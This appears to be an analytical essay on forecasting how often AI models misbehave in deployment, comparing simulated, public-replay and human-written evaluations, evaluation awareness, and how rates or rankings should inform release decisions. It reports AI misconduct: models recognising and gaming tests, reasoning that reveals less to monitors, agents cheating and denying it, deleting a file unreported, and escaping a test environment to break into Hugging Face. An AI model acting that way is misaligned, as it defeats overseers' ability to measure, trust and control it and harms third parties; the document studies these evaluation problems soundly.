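A high correlation is limited evidence of an accurate forecast, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and praised or assisted extremism in fewer than 5. Any forecast that reflects these differences would correlate well with the actual rates. On the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4.

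Comparing the forecast *change* from the previous model's rate with the actual change removes the differences between behaviours. On the same published figures, the two changes have a correlation of 0.39, or 0.73 without one very bad forecast described below. Noise in the previous model's rates affects both changes and probably raises these correlations somewhat. The simulation seems to capture something specific to the new model, but much less than 0.91 suggests.

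Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming the previous model's rates, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. An earlier version of the analysis was more favourable to the simulation, partly because a copying error listed GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting the error made the previous model's rates a stronger baseline.

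The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than the previous rates on 8 of 11. But this comparison favours the simulation. Using the previous rates as a forecast assumes no change, so the error is exactly the size of the change, and selecting large changes selects that forecast's worst cases. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates are about to change. A fairer argument for the simulation is that it can predict a change, which is impossible using the previous rates alone.

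The very bad forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, apart from noise, because the model and the conversations are the same. The replay did not reproduce them, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software than the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about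 2.5, which comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's.

For a typical behaviour, the deployment rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models and changes in what people ask may explain part of this. A generated set could therefore match the real rate one month but not the next, even if neither the set nor the model changed.

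Later forecasts have had less checking. OpenAI reported a median error of 1.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure comes from GPT-5.5 replaying its own conversations. It measures how realistic the simulation is, but not any change in how people use the newer model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much for the two sets of rates to be comparable.

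### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates are close given that the prompts were two or three years old, and they are much closer than the raw scores from the difficult prompts, which were too high by factors of 60 to 1,200 wherever those prompts elicited any misbehaviour.

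WildChat reproduced the order of the models less well. Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and ranked them separately on each of 18 behaviours. The average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested, WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.28. Both results are better than chance, but WildChat would not be much help in choosing between two of these models.

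Capability benchmarks mostly showed the opposite pattern, with the models in the right order but the scores wrong. The models here are successive products of one company and often have similar rates. If every WildChat rate were within a factor of 2.44 of the real one, only models whose real rates differed by a factor of at least about 6 would be certain to keep their order. One of the 27 changes in disallowed content described above was that large. An error that is small compared with the difference between common and rare behaviours can be large compared with the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The WildChat and Petri rankings matched almost perfectly, but they covered a more varied set of models from several developers.

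Some individual estimates were also less accurate than the average error suggests. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones, so a tester who measured 10 cases per 100,000 could not rule out a real rate as low as 1 or as high as 100. Across their five models, the average error for misaligned conduct was a factor of 3.6. It was 4.0 when the grader could not see the model's written reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either.

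### Where the model uses tools

WildChat did worst on six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished a task. Most WildChat conversations are short chats without tools, so a model rarely has the opportunity to do these things. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 above, since these six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours. Errors were also significantly larger on the probability-based score, but common behaviours dominate that score, and several of the six are among the most common. WildChat clearly fits these behaviours less well, but it is hard to say by how much.

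Even private records of agentic work are difficult to replay. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and the files may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

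In such a test, a user set the task, but a language model generates what the agent sees next. At first, when a second model compared a real run with a simulated one, it picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of real tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

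According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 worked through its own past tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, with the difference just about within the margin of error. Seeming real would not have guaranteed this match, so the result is encouraging for generated scenarios generally. But the simulator had a detailed record of the real event to copy from, and a generator that works from a one-paragraph description of a behaviour has nothing comparable.

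### Models that can tell a test from real use

A test can also give the wrong rate because the model detects that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in traditional tests, simulated deployments and real conversations. They showed each finished conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, meaning any discussion of how somebody would grade or monitor it.

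| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

*Evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, from Williams and colleagues. The middle row covers alignment tests only.*

Simulated deployments looked much more like real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities. According to a reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' announcement, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can also make a model suspect a test in both real and simulated conversations.

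Human-written prompts can still be recognizable as tests. One of the traditional tests was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The classifier seemed to rely mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", which generated and human-written sets could share. OpenAI says many of its other tests use prompts from real conversations and avoid this problem, so recognition is unlikely to be why results on the difficult prompts predicted rates in real use so poorly.

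The first row of the table shows what a model can work out when asked. The second row is more relevant to behaviour and far lower, although a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Both rows describe only one model, but rankings depend on how much recognition differs between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large difference. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

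Astra also behaved better, with 34 serious violations to Sol's 73. Its greater awareness of being tested could have produced some of that improvement, so OpenAI repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations on those tasks, compared with 53% fewer overall. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference. However, the check depends on models writing down what they suspect, and according to the same system card, Astra's written reasoning reveals less to monitors than Sol's does.

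Purpose-built tests made Astra more suspicious than replayed work did. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found explicit awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. (Apollo used different scenarios and its own measurements, so 50.6% and 9.6% are only roughly comparable.)

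### Converting a test score into a deployment rate

If a suite exaggerates every model's rate by the same rule, a developer can learn the rule from models already in use and apply it to the next one. Williams and colleagues tried this with the difficult prompts. For each behaviour they fitted

log(deployment rate) = α × log(test score) + β

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test score. Here β sets the overall scale, and α determines how strongly the deployment rate responds to the score. If α is 1, doubling the score doubles the rate.

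For graphic violence, the three earlier models scored 9.1%, 14.5% and 9.1% on the test and had deployment rates of 7.7, 11.3 and 11.4 per 100,000. The best fit has an α of about 0.4, which means the deployment rate rises by about a third when the score doubles. For GPT-5.4, which scored 16.9%, the fit predicts a rate of 12.1 per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7.

| Behaviour | Test score | Converted score | Simulation | Previous model | Actual |
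|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent crime | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
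| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

*Three forecasts of GPT-5.4's deployment rates, and the actual rates, from Williams and colleagues. All columns after the test score are per 100,000 replies.*

Conversion removed most of the thousandfold exaggeration. For seven of the nine behaviours, the converted score was within a factor of about 2 of the actual rate. But the median error was 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the previous model's rates, so the test scores added nothing useful to what OpenAI already knew from the last release. The simulation scored better on average than conversion (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmed because they had corrected a mistake in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

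The two worst conversions involve scores of zero. On non-violent crime, the earlier models had scored between 7.7% and 16.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.0%. The forecast extended the fitted line far below any score used to fit it, and came out 16 times too low. On extremism, all the earlier models had scored zero as well. After Jeffreys smoothing, their scores depended only on how many prompts the tester ran, so the line for extremism contained no information about behaviour.

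For sexual content, the fitted slope has the wrong sign. Among the three earlier models, those with higher test scores had lower deployment rates, so the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 scored 6.7%, up from its predecessor's 3.9%, and the formula therefore predicted that the deployment rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. It rose to 110.2. A developer who used only the increase in the score would have predicted the direction correctly. The slope for violent crime also has the wrong sign. When two numbers are estimated from three models, a single unusual model can reverse the slope, and there is almost no way to notice.

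More models would help with that, but not if the distortion differs from model to model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the same test score for graphic violence, yet GPT-5.2's deployment rate was about one and a half times as high. No formula that uses only the score can give both models the right rate. A change of grader, policy or prompts also invalidates the old fit, and OpenAI says all of these change over time.

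A generated set could go through the same procedure, with the advantage that a developer can generate enough scenarios to avoid scores of zero. The developer would still need several earlier models with known deployment rates and would have to score them on the current version of the set. A reasonable minimum test would be to leave out each earlier model in turn, forecast its rate from the others, and check that the forecasts are more accurate than using the previous model's rate as the prediction.

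### Correcting the judge is not enough

One statistical method can look like a shortcut to a deployment rate. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge model's labels for many runs with human labels for a small random sample of them:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

Suppose a judge flags 4.7% of 100,000 runs. People label 500 of these runs and find the behaviour in 2.0%, while the judge flagged 4.4% of the same 500. The judge overcounts by 2.4 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected rate is 4.7 − 2.4 = 2.3%. This correction removes the judge's bias, and the result is more precise than the 500 human labels alone if the judge is reasonably accurate. But it estimates what people would have found in those 100,000 runs, and it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of scenarios. If the runs came from difficult prompts,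 the result is an accurate rate for difficult prompts, which could still be a thousand times the deployment rate.

Using human labels to correct the grader's mistakes on replayed real conversations would work with a sample whose situations are already representative. Rare behaviours would require many labels, because 500 random replies would usually contain no real case. People would have to label mostly replies that the grader flagged, plus some that it passed, and weight the two groups by their shares of all replies.

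## Which decisions need an order and which need a rate

Some decisions about a model depend only on whether it behaves better than an alternative, while others depend on how often it misbehaves. The four imaginary models from the beginning, which misbehaved in 2%, 4%, 6% and 20% of runs on the human-written set, show how using a generated set for the wrong kind of decision can mislead a developer.

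### Two decisions about the same four models

| Rule | Human-written set | Generated set 1 | Generated set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only the safest model | A | A | C |
| Release every model under 10% | A, B, C | none | A, B, C |

*What a developer would release on the evidence of each set.*

Choosing C instead of A would triple the misbehaviour. If the human-written rates held in real use, that would mean 60,000 incidents in a million tasks instead of 20,000.

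Under the 10% limit, a developer using set 1 would hold back three acceptable models, but that error is at least a cautious one. A generated set on which every model scored a tenth of its human-written rate would also have a tau of 1, but D would score 2% on it and pass.

Even for choosing the safest model, *regret* is a better measure than tau. This is decision theorists' term for how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available. Set 2 leads to a regret of 4 points. If it had swapped only A and B, the regret would have been 2 points.

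If every generated rate is within *e* points of the human-written one, models more than 2*e* points apart keep their order, so the chosen model can be at most 2*e* points worse than the best (6 points for set 2). A set that orders similar models badly can therefore still be good enough for choosing between them if the developer can accept a few points of extra misbehaviour, which may be fine for flattery but would not be for sabotage.

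### The argument for order

The case for asking only for rank agreement has three premises:

1. The mix of scenarios in a behavioural test is arbitrary, so the level of a rate has no meaning of its own.
2. Distortions that affect all models alike cancel out in a comparison.
3. Most choices in developing a model are comparisons.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and task, which supports the claim about arbitrary mixes. But if a rate is meaningless because someone else would have picked other scenarios, the order of two similar models is doubtful too, since a different mix can reverse it. One could reply that the order only has to hold across *reasonable* mixes, and that it usually does for models that are far apart. That seems right, but it supports only the weaker premise that order is more stable than rate.

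Rates also have a clear meaning when the scenarios are a random sample from a defined population. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that it is sufficient for the items to be independent of the models, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. A generated set could meet all three conditions for the population of "scenarios that this generator writes from this description". But many people would like to know a model's rate in ordinary use, and nobody needs to know its rate in that population.

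Distortions cancel only if the models being compared share them, and a new model is the most likely not to. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test more than three times as often as its predecessor's. Developers often compare versions of a single model, though, and these share nearly all their training and probably react to a test's oddities in the same way. But such versions also behave alike, so a small distortion is enough to reverse their order. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and a developer would have to run several versions on both sets to find out.

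Most choices are comparisons, and Williams and colleagues call direction (whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common) the "simplest question" for deployment decisions too. But the number of decisions of each kind is a poor guide to their importance. A developer who picks the wrong version can still catch the mistake a month later, while a mistaken release reaches the public. Comparisons also become questions of amount when the safer option has a drawback. If A refuses more legitimate requests than C, the developer needs to know *how much* safer A is.

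Someone who relies on rank agreement could argue that a rough estimate of the rate is usually enough, and that a generated set can provide one even when its rates differ from those of the human-written set. This argument is stronger in some cases than in others, as the mitigation example below shows.

### The argument for rates

The opposing argument starts from the claim that a release decision should depend on expected harm. For each kind of misbehaviour,

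expected harm = behaviour rate × exposure × severity,

where exposure is the number of occasions on which the model could misbehave and severity is the average harm per instance. Suppose people receive 500 million replies from a model. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies produces 5,000 incidents, and one that occurs once in 10 million produces 50. If each of the 50 does a thousand times as much harm, the rarer behaviour accounts for ten times the total. The model's rank does not appear anywhere in this calculation.

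Even if developers decide by agreed pass marks instead of sums like this, somebody has to choose the pass marks. It would be hard to explain why a developer tolerates more flattery than sabotage without some judgement about how much harm each does.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the severity term well. Suppose the severity estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the exposure and rate estimates by a factor of 3 each. If the errors are independent and we combine them on a logarithmic scale, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 129. Halving the rate's error to a factor of 1.5 lowers that only to 116, so spending months perfecting the rate would be a waste.

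Rates still matter, although this objection shows that measuring them very precisely is often pointless. The difficult prompts that OpenAI compared with real use overstated some rates by a factor of more than a thousand, which is larger than even this generous uncertainty about severity. And when a developer compares a new model with a released one on the same behaviour, severity is roughly the same for both, so the comparison depends mainly on the rate and the exposure.

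The remaining premise is that the safest of several models may still be unsafe. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Ranking them would identify the least bad model, but that model also cheated.

In another example, Gray Swan's tracker includes a chemical misuse test that measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. That chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these last two figures are only illustrative. Astra is clearly safer than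 Neon, but it may still not be safe enough.

The usual response is that holding back the safest model doesn't make anyone safer if people will use a worse one instead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which concerns what would happen if one developer paused and others did not.

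Deciding whether to release a model because it is safer than its rival requires rates as well as an order. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 5% of tasks and its rival in 8%. Of every 100 tasks that people give the new model, 60 would otherwise have gone to the rival, and people would have done the other 40 without AI. Releasing the new model then causes 5 incidents and prevents 4.8, a slight net increase, because people also use it for tasks they would have done without AI. If the new model misbehaved in 4% of tasks, its release would cause 4 incidents and still prevent 4.8, a net decrease, but its rank would be the same.

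### Choosing a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Choosing between checkpoints is the clearest case where rank agreement is enough, because the developer will pick one anyway and can measure its rate later.

The developer does have to measure the rate after choosing a checkpoint, though. Suppose 20 checkpoints all misbehave 10% of the time, and the developer runs each on 100 scenarios. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 5% on average, just by luck. If the developer chose that checkpoint and reported its score, they would understate its misbehaviour by half, even if the scenarios were perfect. Running the chosen checkpoint on fresh scenarios removes this error, and generated scenarios are easy enough to produce that this is practical.

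### Testing a mitigation

A mitigation is any change meant to reduce misbehaviour, such as extra training or a new instruction. A tester can find out whether it helps from the order alone, by checking whether the model misbehaves less with it than without it. To decide whether the benefit justifies the drawbacks, the tester also needs the size of the effect, and the measured size can differ greatly between two evaluation sets.

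Suppose a mitigation lowers model D's log-odds of misbehaving by 1 in every scenario.

| | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written set | 20% | 8% | 12 | 58% |
| Generated set 1 | 75% | 53% | 22 | 30% |

*Invented figures for one mitigation, rounded to the nearest point.*

The fall on set 1 is almost twice as large as on the human-written set in percentage points, but only about half as large as a proportion of the starting rate. The mitigation also brings D under the 10% limit on the human-written set, which nobody could tell from set 1. The change in log-odds is the same on both sets here, but only because set 1's distortion is a constant shift in log-odds.

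Even the order can be wrong if the developer trained the model on scenarios from the generator that also wrote the test, because the model may have learned to behave well in situations written in that generator's style. Testing with scenarios from another source, preferably including some written by humans, would reveal this.

### No worse than the last model

A popular standard for release is that a new model should be no worse than the one it replaces. This standard is attractive because users are already exposed to the old model, the developer knows its record in real use, and the tester only has to get the order of the two models right.

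One weakness of comparing each model only with the previous one is that small rises can accumulate. Suppose the first model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios and each of the next five releases adds one percentage point, so that the rate doubles to 10%. For each release, the tester runs both the old and new models again on 1,000 scenarios each, and raises an alarm if the new model is significantly worse at the 5% level. Each comparison has only a 19% to 25% chance of detecting the rise, and there is a 29% chance that none of the five does. Medical statisticians call a similar drift *biocreep*. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last approved one, the latest may eventually be no better than a placebo.

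The remedy is to compare each new model with the *first* model as well. A comparison between 5% and 10% on the same number of scenarios would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. The developer could also be required to show that any rise is smaller than some margin, instead of merely failing to find a rise. But a margin is an amount, so the tester would need reasonably accurate rates.

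Another weakness is that the standard ignores exposure. If the rate stays the same while use triples, incidents triple.

The standard is also too demanding if applied strictly. A developer who tracks 20 behaviours with a 5% false alarm rate on each would flag at least one rise in 64% of releases, even if nothing had changed. Some real rises may be acceptable if they are small and other behaviours improve. The developer again needs rates and severities to weigh those rises against the improvements.

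OpenAI does not seem to apply the standard strictly. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks before release, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and the company released it anyway.

The outcome was different for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives OpenAI's explanation in its title, and the wording suggests a fixed standard. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a comparison. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and how it reported what it had done.

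The two accounts are compatible, because the predecessor's scores may have been the bar. The difference would matter if OpenAI had used a generated set that exaggerated every model's misbehaviour equally. A fixed bar could then have held back a model that deserved to pass, whereas a comparison with the predecessor could not.

### Fixed limits

Set 2 led to four correct decisions with a 10% limit, but a developer who had only the generated rates could not have been sure of that. If earlier comparisons had shown that the set's rates are always within 3 points of the human-written ones, the developer could safely pass any model below 7% and reject any above 13%, which settles all four cases. But if they had shown only that the rates are within a factor of 2.5, which is also true of set 2, the human-written rate could be as high as 12.5% for A, with its generated rate of 5%, and as low as 8%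 for D, with its 20%. Only C would be certain to pass.

However, applying a limit does not require accurate rates across the whole range. A developer using set 1 could decide all four cases correctly by moving the limit to anywhere between 44% and 75%. Given the shift of 2.5 in log-odds between the two sets, a limit of 10% corresponds to about 58% on set 1. The developer would in effect be ranking each new model against an imaginary one whose rate is exactly at the limit. This method requires some models with known rates near the limit, and it fails if a new model's rates on the two sets are not related in the same way as those of the old models.

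Developers' published policies mostly use fixed levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI says that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The overview also claims that Astra is significantly harder to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison is not evidence that Astra passed the evaluation by any particular margin.

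The levels in these policies often concern what a model *can* do or how much damage could follow, rather than how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets EU and California rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk by foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A behaviour rate is only one input to judging whether a model poses a risk of that size.

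The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also relies mainly on absolute levels of risk. Under its safety chapter, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and optionally its behavioural tendencies, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. But the Code also has a relative standard, which lets a developer skip some outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have been through the full assessment or have been on sale before the Code appeared, which limits how far the standard can drift.

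New legislation increasingly builds these commitments into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that has promised to stay below a certain level can't prove it has done so by showing that its rivals are worse.

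### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, since AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

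Such arguments often multiply quantities. Suppose an agent attempts something unsafe in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses 5% of the attempts. Then one task in 20,000 ends in an unsafe action that nobody stops, provided the monitor catches all kinds of attempt equally well. If the generated scenarios had understated the agent's rate by a factor of 10, the true figure would be one in 2,000. Knowing that the agent is safer than its predecessor would not help calculate either figure.

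A safety case needs only an upper limit on the rate, though, so exaggerated tests have a legitimate use. If the rule behind set 1 held for a new model that scored 10% on it, that model would misbehave in only about 0.9% of human-written scenarios. A developer could argue that the model did well under more pressure than it will normally meet. The weak point is the assumption that the test is harsher than real use *for this model*. A model that recognises the test may misbehave less often on it than in ordinary work, in which case the test result doesn't give an upper limit.

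### Comparing developers in public

Gray Swan's cheating test of 20 models is a good example of a public ranking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

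The tracker is partly meant to help companies judge the risks of adopting a model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company that has already decided to use an agent can choose one by rank, at least where the gaps are large. Astra would need to cheat on every run of at least 15 more of the 25 scenarios to match Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate, so a somewhat different set of scenarios is very unlikely to reverse their order. Astra's order relative to GPT-6.2 Sol, which has a rate of 1.1%, is less secure, because a 7.5-point increase in Astra's cheating on one scenario would erase the difference.

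A ranking of developers is less well defined than a ranking of models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so whether Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, ranks above Google depends on which Google model is compared.

A company deciding whether to use an agent at all needs a rate, but the published rate may not apply to its tasks. A company that gave Astra 1,000 tasks a day could expect eight cases of cheating a day only if those tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's. It would do better to use the tracker to make a shortlist and then test those models on samples of its own work.

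### When one instance is enough

Sometimes a developer learns more from a single event than from a ranking or a rate. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, tightened its network controls and strengthened its alignment thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the incident as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and neither is a behaviour rate. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught one research model exploiting a configuration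 error to get limited internet access.

The statistics support this reaction. Suppose a developer thinks that a model either never tries to escape or tries, on average, once in 10,000 tasks. One confirmed attempt would rule out "never", but 10,000 tasks without an attempt would favour it by a factor of only 2.7.

For the rarest behaviours there may be no rate to compare. OpenAI does not expect its deployment simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million. If such a failure could kill people, a developer can't wait for enough cases to estimate its frequency. Engineers can also trace the cause of a confirmed case and sometimes remove it, as with the configuration error.

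The same asymmetry applies to evidence from everyday tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view in its title, and InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Frequent cheating on small tasks is therefore a reason to worry about large ones, but it doesn't follow that rare cheating is reassuring. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects strongly to OpenAI drawing broad conclusions about alignment from rates on mundane tasks. That objection seems fair when the feared behaviour would appear only in situations those tasks never create.

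Treating a single case as decisive has problems. A judge may have misread the transcript, or the scenario may have included instructions to do what the model did, so a case should count as "confirmed" only after people have read the run and, if possible, reproduced it. Automatically blocking release over one case would also penalize developers who test thoroughly. If two developers have equally dangerous models that fail once in 10,000 runs, the one who does 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of finding the failure, and the one who does 100,000 is almost certain to find it. A confirmed case should instead trigger an investigation, and every developer should publish how many runs it did and how it chose the scenarios.

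A generated set used for this kind of search has to reach situations people would not have thought of, and produce transcripts realistic enough for a reviewer to tell whether the model would have done the same thing outside the test. It doesn't have to agree with a human-written set in order or in rate.
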